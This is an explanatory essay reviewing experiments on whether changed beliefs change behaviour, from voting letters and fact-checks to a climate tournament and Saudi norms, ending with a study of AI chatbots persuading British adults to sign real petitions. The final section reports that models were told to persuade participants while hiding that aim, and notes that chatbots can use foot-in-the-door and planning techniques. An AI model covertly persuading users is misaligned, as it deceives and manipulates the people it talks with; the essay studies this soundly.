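Much of what stopped the first passenger was inconvenience, which seems to be a common obstacle. In the comparison by Albarracín and colleagues, programmes that improved access to a behaviour did better than those that tried to change what people thought of it. In the extreme case, people lack the means to act, and no change in belief can make up for that. For example, a tenant who becomes convinced that heat pumps save money still cannot install one in a landlord's house.

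People may also fail to act on a belief because doing so would mean giving up something they value. A smoker may fully accept that cigarettes kill people and still smoke because they enjoy it. Someone who comes to believe that a vaccine is safe may refuse it because their family would be angry. A chatbot that argues only about safety could convince this person completely without changing the family's reaction, which is the real obstacle.

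Some beliefs have nothing at stake. A person who becomes convinced that Richard III did not murder his nephews has no decision to make about it. Voting is a less obvious example. In a review of field experiments on turnout, Gerber and Green (2017) set out the standard economic account, in which a person votes if

*pB* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that one vote decides the election, *B* is the person's gain if their candidate wins, and *C* is the cost of voting. This is the refund model with a very small probability. If a victory is worth £10,000 to someone and their vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result, the expected gain is a tenth of a penny. Convincing them that a victory is worth twice as much raises the expected gain to a fifth of a penny, which is still too little to justify the walk to the polling station.

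Since millions of people vote anyway, theorists added a term *D* for the satisfaction of doing one's duty, so that a person votes if *pB* + *D* > *C*. In this account, persuading people about the candidates should hardly affect whether they vote. It could still affect whom they vote for, since someone already holding a ballot paper can switch without extra effort. Evidence from campaign mail fits this account. Gerber and Green pooled 19 experiments on letters that argued for a candidate or a cause, and found an average effect on turnout of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12). The Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues also fits, since it shifted preferences between the candidates without making either side's supporters significantly more likely to say they would vote.

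Habit and forgetting work differently, because they keep people from weighing what they would gain and lose by acting. A commuter who has driven to work for ten years does not consider the bus every morning. Someone who means to claim a refund may not think of it again until the deadline has passed. More argument won't help these people, since they already believe enough to act. But it is easy to overestimate how often a reminder is enough. Gerber and Green describe 13 experiments in which nearly a quarter of a million people received emails urging them to vote. The effects were negligible, perhaps because few people forget that an election is happening.

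An experiment that finds a change in belief but not in behaviour usually does not show which of these obstacles was responsible, and this matters for judging the risk. If the obstacle was a tedious form, a persuader who also offers to fill it in may change behaviour where argument alone did not. If the belief was not relevant to any decision, there may be no further cause for concern.

### When the answer changes but the belief does not

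A questionnaire can also record a change of belief that never happened. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) points out that acting usually has consequences, whereas stating a belief in an anonymous survey often has none. When a wrong answer has no consequences, even a weak motive can determine what people say.

One such motive is the wish to please the researcher, which can produce what psychologists call a *demand effect*. Persuasion experiments seem especially open to this bias. Random assignment does not remove it, because only the treated group has learned which answer the persuader wanted.

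The direct evidence is fairly reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five earlier experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what result the researchers expected. This did not change the treatment effects, and even offering people money to give the expected answer did not consistently change them. However, the participants mostly read short texts, and people may find it harder to disappoint a persuader who has talked with them and answered their objections.

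Survey answers may also express loyalty. Democrats and Republicans in the United States often disagree about plain facts, such as whether inflation rose under a particular president. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues tested whether the two groups really believed different things by offering a random subset of participants small payments for correct answers. The payments cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Many participants had apparently given answers that favoured their party when they knew they didn't know the correct one.

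This experiment does not show that partisan answers are generally insincere, because people who want the money may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, even if they don't believe it. The political scientist Adam Berinsky, in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), also found little sign that people who endorsed political rumours were only pretending to believe them. Answering to show support for one's side may therefore be common on questions about the economy and rare on conspiracy theories. When a persuasive message changes an answer of this kind, it changes how someone shows that support, and there is no reason to expect them to behave as if they had learned a fact.

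### Beliefs that people profess but do not use

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier offer another explanation, that people can sincerely hold a belief in a way that rarely affects what they do. Sperber distinguishes *intuitive* beliefs, which people form through perception and everyday inference and rely on without thinking, from *reflective* beliefs, which they hold because they see some reason to accept them, such as trust in the person who told them. For example, people who see a wall walk round it, but they may never draw a practical conclusion from a religious doctrine that they accept and only half understand.

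In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier applies this distinction to the 2016 "Pizzagate" rumour that senior Democrats were running a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a rifle to free the children. Most people who accepted the rumour did nothing, and some left the restaurant a one-star review, which would be a strange response from someone who thought children were being abused there. Mercier takes this as a sign that most of them held the belief only reflectively.

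Their inaction is limited evidence that they only professed the belief, because storming a building is dangerous and illegal. Someone who was entirely convinced might still stay at home, just as the second passenger did not fill in the form. If inaction is the only sign that a belief is merely professed, then calling it "professed" describes the inaction but does not explain it. A belief accepted on another person's word can also guide action. Most people believe that germs cause disease because others told them so, which makes the belief reflective in Sperber's sense, and they wash their hands because of it.

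A better test would look for easy, low-risk acts that a real believer would obviously want to perform, such as keeping their own children away from the restaurant. If people who profess the rumour will not do even that, difficulty or risk cannot explain their inaction, and Mercier's interpretation becomes much more plausible.

### Social pressure at election time

An influential demonstration that behaviour can change without persuasion comes from a primary election in Michigan in August 2006. For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer randomly assigned 180,002 households to receive one of four letters shortly before the election, or no letter. About 20,000 households received each letter, and 99,999 served as the control group. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty and vote, and three of them added some pressure. The researchers then used public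 records, rather than people's own accounts, to check who had voted.

| Letter | What it added to the appeal to duty | Turnout | Difference from no letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | – | 29.7% | – |
| Civic Duty | Nothing | 31.5% | +1.8 pp |
| Hawthorne | Notice that researchers would check whether the recipient voted | 32.2% | +2.5 pp |
| Self | The household's own voting record, with a promise to send an updated one | 34.5% | +4.8 pp |
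| Neighbors | The voting records of the household and its neighbours, with the same promise | 37.8% | +8.1 pp |

Gerber and colleagues did not ask recipients what they believed, so the claim that no belief changed rests on what the letters contained. All four letters appealed to duty, and none gave a reason to prefer any candidate. The Neighbors letter still raised turnout by 6.3 percentage points more than the letter that appealed only to duty. The researchers explain this by splitting the *D* in the voting formula into two parts, the private satisfaction of voting and the social consequences of other people finding out. The second part depends on how likely a person thinks it is that others will find out, which the letters altered. So recipients probably did change one belief, about whether their neighbours would find out if they voted, and a questionnaire about the candidates or the duty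 to vote could have missed it.

Many people who received the Neighbors letter called to demand that the researchers take them off the mailing list. A campaign that chose among the four letters by asking people which one they liked could well have rejected the Neighbors letter, even though it worked best.

Each letter cost 30 cents to print and send, so the Neighbors letter produced an extra vote for $1.93, compared with about $20 for door-to-door canvassing. Its effect on people's underlying tendency to vote was about the same for frequent and occasional voters. But everyone in the sample had voted in the 2004 general election, and the primary had few important contests, so many people who were willing to vote would otherwise have stayed at home.

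Later experiments have confirmed that social pressure raises turnout, though usually by less. Gerber and Green pooled 15 studies of letters that showed people their voting record and found an average increase of 2.3 percentage points (1.3 to 3.3), compared with 0.5 for other letters that did not argue for a side. The increase was smaller than the original 8.1 points partly because the letters were milder. The published results may also have come mostly from quiet elections, or journals may have been more willing to print large effects. To test this, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *The Generalizability of Social Pressure Effects on Turnout Across High-Salience Electoral Contexts*, analysed a version of the Self letter tested on 1.96 million people in 17 states, where it raised turnout by about 0.7 percentage points.

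*Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green and colleagues, 2017) found that the Neighbors letter had a smaller but still sizeable effect in a prominent election, and that recipients were still more likely to vote in the presidential election several months later. The effect did not last as well in Michigan, where the excitement of the 2008 presidential contest overshadowed it, according to *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised experiments.

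A similar contrast appeared in a Facebook experiment during the 2010 US midterm elections, which Gerber and Green also describe. A banner announcing election day, with a link for finding a polling place, had no effect on turnout. The same banner with pictures of up to six friends who had already voted raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. The effect was small, but the two banners gave the same information about the election and differed only in the pictures of friends who had voted.

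### Starting with a small request

Psychologists have long claimed that people become more willing to do a large favour if they have first agreed to a small one. Salespeople call this getting a *foot in the door*. For *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the household soaps they used. Three days later the caller asked whether five or six men could visit for two hours to list every household product in the home. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

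In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in their front garden. When this was the first request, 17% agreed, but 76% agreed if they had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. Among people who had first signed a petition to keep California beautiful, just under half agreed, even though the petition was unrelated to road safety.

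The researchers offered no new arguments for the large request in either experiment, but they recorded only whether people said yes. No one searched any cupboards or put up any large signs, so the results are closer to measures of intention than of behaviour, and some of the people who agreed might have backed out when the men arrived.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that meta-analyses tend to find small effects and that no later study has reproduced the size of the original ones.

 

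*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct repetition of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

The usual explanation is that people who have done a small favour come to see themselves as helpful and then act accordingly. If so, their beliefs about themselves change, which a survey about soap or road safety would not detect. Dolinski (2009) presents evidence that seriously challenges this explanation. The effect is also so unreliable that there may be little for any theory to explain.

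### Plans that supply the prompt

If-then plans, or implementation intentions, are meant for people who already want to act. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the "if" part specifies when and where to act and the "then" part specifies how, so that the chosen situation triggers the behaviour. A passenger might decide, "If I sit down with my coffee on Saturday, then I will fill in the refund form." In the decision model, this plan supplies the missing prompt without changing the passenger's belief, the value of the refund or the length of the form.

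*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans, with more than 8,000 participants. Making a plan improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations on average. Behaviour changed less, by 0.38 standard deviations, in the experiments on attitudes that Sheeran and colleagues collected, although the two sets of studies covered different behaviours.

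Effects in elections have been far smaller. Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, ran an experiment with 287,228 people during the 2008 US presidential election campaign. Callers asked some of them what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. This raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among the people the callers reached, whereas a standard call encouraging people to vote had no significant effect. When about half of people vote, 4.1 points is 0.08 standard deviations, about an eighth of the average effect in the meta-analysis. The increase was 9.1 points in households with only one eligible voter, perhaps because people who live with other voters tend to make plans anyway.

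Even this may be too optimistic. Gerber and Green note that the three planning questions accounted for only 2.1 of the 4.1 points. Two other studies found negligible effects from planning calls, and a third found that a mailed version raised turnout by 0.5 points. *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout* (Anderson, Loewen and McGregor, 2018) tested planning questions online during the 2015 Canadian election and found that they raised turnout only among people who had also received information about how to vote. That makes sense, since it is hard to plan a trip to a polling station without knowing where it is or what to bring.

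Asking people to predict whether they will vote has an even worse record of raising turnout. In 1984 the question appeared to raise turnout by 23 percentage points among a few dozen students. The same researchers found no effect in 1986 or 1987, and a replication about ten times the size of the first study found an effect of −0.1 points. These later results suggest that researchers can ask people about their intentions without greatly changing the behaviour they want to observe.

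Developers can build any of these techniques into a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested instructions based on if-then planning and on escalating requests.

### When the action comes first

Action can also change belief. The best-known explanation is Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs and may relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was enough to justify the lie, while the students paid $1 could relieve their discomfort only by coming to believe that the tasks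 had been enjoyable.

Later researchers usually varied freedom of choice instead of payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own views and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. In theory, people who write the essay freely should change their attitudes more, because they cannot blame the experimenter. One such experiment, by Croyle and Cooper (1983), found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations between the groups. That is very large for psychology, but each group had only ten people.

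*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated an induced-compliance experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Students wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, in most places higher tuition fees. The researchers reminded one group that taking part was voluntary and simply told another to begin. A third group was free to refuse but wrote about a neutral topic.

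Whether students had freely chosen to argue for the policy made almost no difference to their final attitude towards it (*d* = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). But those who had chosen freely were more favourable to it than those who had written the neutral essay (*d* = 0.26, 0.18 to 0.34). Arguing for something therefore seems to make people like it slightly more, though the students still disliked the policy overall.

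Students who argued against their own views may have changed their attitudes because they persuaded themselves while thinking of arguments, rather than because of dissonance. They did feel more conflicted and uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who wrote by choice, the ones who felt worst ended up less favourable to the policy they had argued for, and Vaidis and colleagues found no evidence that discomfort caused the change in attitude.

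Critics replied that the experiment had not restricted choice enough, since students in the group without the reminder still rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 on a 1-to-9 scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer in *When Replication Fails* that some earlier studies reported the classic effect even though participants felt freer than that. They accept that one failed replication does not disprove the theory. But the older evidence is weak, because most of the experiments they list had fewer than 25 people per group.

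The 0.26 figure comes from writing arguments, and it is unclear whether signing a petition or giving money changes attitudes in the same way. If it does, an experiment that lets people act before they rate their attitudes could record an attitude change that the action caused. An increase in both action and attitudes would then not show that people acted because they had changed their minds.

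## What happened in field experiments that succeeded in changing beliefs?

Some researchers have changed what people believe and then checked what those people did, with very mixed results. Americans who learned that crime had fallen did not think measurably worse of the candidate who had told them it was rising. Dominican schoolboys who learned how much educated men earn stayed in school longer. Under the decision model, one possible reason for the difference is that a new belief should change behaviour only if it makes some action worthwhile. These experiments are a rough test of the model, because none was designed to test it and some measured attitudes or intentions instead of actions.

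### Corrected facts and support for a candidate

In his speech to the 2016 Republican convention, Donald Trump described a country with rising crime, although official figures showed that violent crime had fallen a long way since the early 1990s. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when voters read a fact-check. The researchers surveyed 1,203 people through the polling firm Morning Consult and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A control group read about birdwatching. The others read a news article about Trump's claim, either on its own or with FBI figures that contradicted it. In two further versions, Trump's campaign chairman disputed the figures.

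Trump's supporters accepted the correction. In the Morning Consult sample, their average answer on whether crime had risen was 4.17 out of 5 without the fact-check, 3.31 with it, and about 3.6 when the campaign chairman disputed the figures. But their opinion of Trump hardly changed. His favourability fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale in one sample and by 0.21 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. Pooling the two samples gives a fall of 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.03, which excludes a large loss of support but not a small one.

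The second experiment, run on the night of the first presidential debate, tested a fact-check of Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. The fact-check moved his supporters' beliefs about unemployment there by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Five days later they were somewhat less likely to say that he had won the debate, but their intention to vote for him had not measurably changed.

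A voter who learns that crime has fallen loses one reason to support Trump but keeps the others, such as party loyalty or dislike of Hillary Clinton. Only someone close to undecided would switch because of a single fact, and Nyhan and colleagues' analysis excluded the few people who supported neither candidate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that committed supporters can accept an unwelcome fact without switching candidates, but it provides little evidence about undecided voters.

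Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) tested fact-checks of Trump's false claims about the 2020 election in the weeks before the vote. The fact-checks increased people's confidence in the election's integrity, mainly among Democrats and independents, but the study found no evidence that they affected voting.

*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), an earlier experiment led by Nyhan, involved 1,759 American parents, some of whom read a refutation of the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. The refutation made parents less likely to believe the claim. But among parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, it also reduced the stated intention to vaccinate a future child. Perhaps it prompted them to think of their other objections.

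This result concerns a subgroup and a hypothetical child, so it is weak evidence about what parents do when they have a real appointment. It also differs from the better-known "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the false belief itself. Nyhan and colleagues note that Wood and Porter looked for that effect on 52 issues and did not find it.

### A tournament of climate messages

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. It was a tournament, which compares many treatments on the same outcomes. The researchers assigned each person to one of 11 short exercises or messages, or to a control group that read a literary passage, and then recorded four outcomes.

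| Outcome | Scale | Most effective treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies | 0 to 100 | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share climate information online | Yes or no | "Doom and gloom" messages | +12.1 pp |
| Trees planted | 0 to 8 | None | No increase |

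Participants could have real trees planted by searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight. The task was dull and voluntary, so it measured effort better than a question about intentions would have.

The three treatments that did best on belief, policy support and sharing all reduced tree planting, so an organisation that chose its message by any of these survey outcomes would have picked one that made people plant fewer trees. However, the treatments that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, and people may have run out of patience with the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each treatment took, five of the 11 appeared to increase planting. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it shows only what might happen if time were no constraint.

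The experiment is less informative about whether changed beliefs lead to action. Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, and the best treatment raised it by only 2.3 points. If belief had a moderate influence on tree planting, a change that small would have an effect too slight to notice. About half of the participants also completed all eight pages, so they could not have done more.

People who supported climate policies more strongly planted more trees, overall and within each of the 12 groups. The survey answers therefore helped to predict who would plant trees, though they were a poor guide to which treatment would increase planting. In a linked forecasting study, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither could accurately predict the effects on tree planting.

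Some climate messages may still work. A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), found that telling people their carbon footprint, as major environmental agencies recommend, did not change behaviour, but that other strategies were more effective.

### What schoolboys believed about wages

In the Dominican Republic in 2001, men who had finished secondary school earned about 41% more than men who had stopped after primary school. Boys in the last year of compulsory schooling thought the difference was about 9%, and 42% expected no difference. *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (Jensen, 2010) tested whether correcting this mistake would keep them in school.

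Interviewers surveyed 2,250 boys, 15 from each sampled school. At a random half of the schools, they ended the survey by reading out the average earnings of men with each level of education, then repeated the main figures. Jensen's team returned four to six months later to ask the boys again what they expected to earn, and followed their schooling for four years. The team confirmed most of the reports about schooling with the schools. The table shows the information's effect separately for boys from households with below-median and above-median income per person.

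| Effect of the information | All boys | Poorer half | Better-off half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected monthly gain from secondary school (Dominican pesos) | +367 | +344 | +386 |
| Returned to school the next year | +4.1 pp | +0.6 pp | +7.2 pp |
| Finished secondary school | +2.3 pp | −1.0 pp | +5.4 pp |
| Years of schooling completed | +0.20 | +0.04 | +0.33 |

The change in belief was large, about 0.9 standard deviations, and the boys still held the new belief months after a conversation that took a few minutes. The extra 0.20 years of schooling is a substantial effect for a treatment that consisted of reading out some figures. (The increase in the share who finished secondary school was not statistically significant.)

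The poorer and better-off halves of the sample changed their beliefs by about the same amount, but the better-off boys stayed in school 0.33 years longer, compared with only 0.04 years for the poorer boys. Jensen's explanation, which fits the decision model, is that poor families could not afford more schooling even when their sons wanted it. This comparison calls for some caution because Jensen did not design the experiment around it and the difference is only borderline statistically significant.

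In this case, the correlation between beliefs and behaviour did not overstate the effect of changing beliefs. Among boys who received no information, those who expected secondary school to raise their wages by 1,000 pesos more completed 0.37 more years of school, after adjustment for family background and school performance. The experiment implied a gain of 0.63 years for the same difference in expectations, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two differ. By contrast, the programmes that Albarracín and colleagues reviewed had smaller effects than the correlations suggested. One reason the correlation was not larger here may be that teenagers' guesses about wages are a noisy measure of what they believe, and noise weakens a correlation. Changing expectations affected schooling even though expectations explained only 1 or 2% of the variation in it.

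### What Saudi men believed about other men

Sometimes people act on their beliefs about other people's opinions. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, when Saudi husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives took a job. In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But when offered a prize for guessing how many of the others in the room would agree, they guessed 63% on average, even though they came from the same neighbourhood and many knew one another.

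The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that helps women find jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men and asked what had happened since.

| Outcome | Not shown the true figure | Shown the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
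| *Three to five months later* | | |
| Estimated share of neighbours who approve | 43.9% | 56.6% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in employment was not statistically significant, and some of the other results are based on few people. Eleven wives of men who saw the true figure had interviews, compared with two in the other group. The husbands also reported the later outcomes themselves, and any who remembered what the researchers had shown them may have wanted to give a pleasing answer.

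A second experiment avoids that problem. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing shoppers in malls for 20% more pay. It told a random subset of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall job by 15 percentage points, from 18%. The share who chose it and turned up for work, according to company records, rose by 11 percentage points, from 15%. Most of the effect on the women's stated choices therefore carried over to their behaviour.

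Nearly all the men in the first experiment already approved of women working, so a questionnaire about their own attitudes would probably have missed the effect. The new information removed a reason not to act on that approval, namely the fear that other men would think badly of them. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again, so they cannot rule out that a few changed those too. But the effect was just as large among men who had approved from the start.

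*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey by other researchers of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working. But it found markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects their families, so correcting people's beliefs about others' views on those questions might not have the same effect.

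### Vaccination messages that worked on paper

Health agencies often choose messages by asking people whether a message would make them want a vaccine or asking experts what they think will work. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, checked both methods against behaviour. They sent text messages about COVID-19 boosters in three randomised trials with 314,824 people in total. One trial used messages that had raised vaccination in an earlier field experiment, reported in the same team's *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021). Another used a message that had raised people's intentions in an online study, and the third used messages that scientists and members of the public had favoured.

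Simple reminders, and reminders worded to make people feel that a vaccine dose already belonged to them, had changed behaviour before and did so again. Messages chosen for their effect on intentions, or because people expected them to work, did no better than a simple reminder. These included texts that addressed misconceptions about the vaccine and texts that suggested getting the booster and a flu jab together.

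Carnegie Mellon University's *Ownership Language in Text Reminders Yields Action*, a news article about the research, quotes the conclusion that such messages "did not work in the field". That is slightly too strong, because a message that does no better than a reminder can still do better than no message. Vaccination records also cannot show why the extra content added nothing. Recipients may have ignored it, read it without changing their minds, or become more positive about the vaccine without booking an appointment, and only the last would be belief change without behaviour change.

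Even successful programmes of this kind tend to have small effects. *Using communication to boost vaccination* (Kappes, Toma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed evaluations of eight large programmes that promoted routine vaccinations. The two statistically significant increases were 0.59 and 0.16 percentage points, or about six and two extra people vaccinated per thousand. Kappes and colleagues advise agencies to expect smaller effects than academic studies report.

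### Surveys that matched real votes

Survey answers are sometimes a good guide to behaviour. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, and gave voters a short description of each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto estimated how much each characteristic, such as the applicant's country of origin, affected these votes and the answers of Swiss citizens who judged hypothetical applicants in a survey. When respondents compared two applicants side by side, the survey estimates were within 2 percentage points of the referendum estimates on average.

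The survey did well because it closely reproduced the real decision. In line with Ajzen and Fishbein's compatibility principle, respondents came from the same population as the voters, saw the same kind of information and made much the same choice. Voting against an applicant also takes no more effort than voting for one. The survey would have been less informative about whether people would vote at all. The result supports using survey choices to predict similar real choices. It does not show that persuasion carries over from surveys to real choices, because the researchers changed the applicants' characteristics and not the voters' beliefs.

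In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Contacting voters long before election day sometimes changed the preferences they reported soon afterwards, but the effect faded before the vote.

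Because ballots are secret, most of these experiments also relied on voters' own accounts of whom they supported. Contact close to the election usually did not change even what people told an interviewer, so persuasion failed at an earlier stage than in the fact-checking experiments. The fading of early effects is more relevant here, because a changed preference cannot affect a vote if it has disappeared by election day.

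### When a new belief changes behaviour

Four conditions could explain why only some of these changes in belief affected behaviour: whether the belief is relevant to a decision the person already faces, whether they would gain from acting on it, how hard it is to act, and how soon they get the chance. The table compares the four main experiments on the first three conditions.

| New belief | Decision it bore on | Personal gain from acting | Main obstacle | Effect on behaviour |
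|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime has fallen | Whom to support, as one reason among many | Little | Loyalty to the candidate | No measurable change in support or voting intention |
| Climate change is close | None that people already faced | None | A dull task | No increase in tree planting |
| Secondary school pays well | Whether to stay in school | Higher wages | Poverty, for some | More schooling, mainly for better-off boys |
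| Other men approve of women working | Whether a wife should look for a job | Extra household income | Fear of disapproval | More sign-ups and job applications |

The results best fit the explanation that changing a belief changes behaviour when the belief is relevant to a decision. The Dominican boys were about to decide whether to stay in school, and their expected wages were central to that choice. The size of the change in belief explains the results less well. Trump's supporters changed their beliefs about crime by nearly a whole point on a five-point scale, with no measurable effect on their support for him.

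One of the 11 treatments in the climate tournament, like the Saudi experiment, corrected people's beliefs about what others think. It had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share information. The Saudi men had a specific reason to care what their neighbours thought, since people would notice if their wives went out to work. Participants who planted trees through an anonymous online survey probably had no disapproval to fear.

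The effect of personal gain is harder to judge, because the two experiments where behaviour clearly changed both offered it and were also the ones where the belief was most relevant to a decision. People do sometimes act without it. In the climate tournament, half of the participants completed all eight pages of a tedious task for no reward. Personal gain may matter most when acting requires a sacrifice, as when a family that needs the wages gives them up for another year of school.

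The best evidence that obstacles matter is Jensen's comparison of poorer and better-off boys, who received the same information and changed their beliefs about equally. A large vaccination experiment fits less easily. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, found that free rides added nothing to the effect of a reminder, though they should help if inconvenience is what stops willing people from getting vaccinated.

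A plausible explanation is that few of the people in the experiment had been staying away for lack of transport, so removing that obstacle could help only a few. This is consistent with the idea that obstacles matter, but it also makes the idea less useful, because any failure can be explained afterwards by saying that the researchers removed the wrong obstacle. To predict whether a new belief will change behaviour, researchers have to find out beforehand what is stopping people. The Saudi researchers did this by measuring how far the men underestimated one another's approval. Their information raised sign-ups from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who had not overestimated support for women working, and had no significant effect on men who had overestimated it, although the difference between the two groups was not itself statistically significant.

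Whether a changed belief affects behaviour seems to depend on whether it lasts until the decision, not simply on how soon people can act. Participants in the climate tournament could plant trees within minutes but planted no more than the control group, while the Dominican boys were still completing more schooling years later. The boys' higher expectations survived for months, but the preferences that early campaign contact created had faded by election day.

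An early opportunity to act can also commit people to something that outlasts the belief. Saudi men signed their wives up for a service that emailed job advertisements every week, so part of the later rise in applications may have come from those emails. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, people could sign a petition immediately after talking with the AI, so a new belief had no time to fade.

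## Do the AI conversations that change minds most also change behaviour most?

A campaign that can only test its chatbot with a questionnaire needs to know whether the version that does best there would also collect the most signatures. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and three colleagues, tested this in two experiments with British adults. Both gave strong evidence that talking to an AI made people much more likely to sign a real petition. As mentioned earlier, effects on support did not correlate with effects on signing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the two are unrelated.

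### How the experiments worked

The researchers ran one experiment in September 2025 with 8,000 participants and another in March 2026 with 9,950. Some people took part in both, so the 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, paid them about £12 an hour, and randomly assigned each person one of eight petitions run by real British organisations. For example, the Woodland Trust wanted governments to protect trees, Liberty opposed facial recognition, and Refugee Action wanted to lift the ban on asylum seekers working. The March experiment replaced two of the petitions.

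Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation on seven-point scales. Most then talked with a leading model that had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth, the control group, talked with a model about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. The conversations averaged 4.9 turns and seven minutes.

Afterwards everyone answered the same rating questions again, and the researchers asked whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Because participants gave their ratings before they signed, signing cannot have caused the changes in attitude.

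The control group had not discussed the petition before the researchers asked them to sign it. The measured effect therefore combines the AI's persuasion with the effects of hearing about the petition for several minutes and being asked to sign it. A third group that received a short written appeal would have helped separate these effects.

The September experiment had 15 conditions, combining five models with three types of instruction. The instructions were to give facts about the petition's subject, to give facts about the organisation, or to follow a persuasion prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. The March experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, with about 1,000 people in each and 2,000 in the control group.

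### Effects on signing, giving and support

| Outcome | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Gave from their own study bonus | +£0.08 | – |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p each for the organisation | +2.3 (maximum 100) | – |
| Support for the petition | +0.20 SD with facts about its subject, +0.07 SD with random prompts | +0.15 SD |
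| Support for the organisation | Not listed here | +0.18 SD |

(SD stands for standard deviations. The two experiments set up the choice about charity money differently, so the figures in that row are not directly comparable.)

The clicking result is the least secure. It comes partly from a single petition, on child poverty, and is no longer statistically significant when that petition is excluded. The effect on signing was fairly consistent across petitions.

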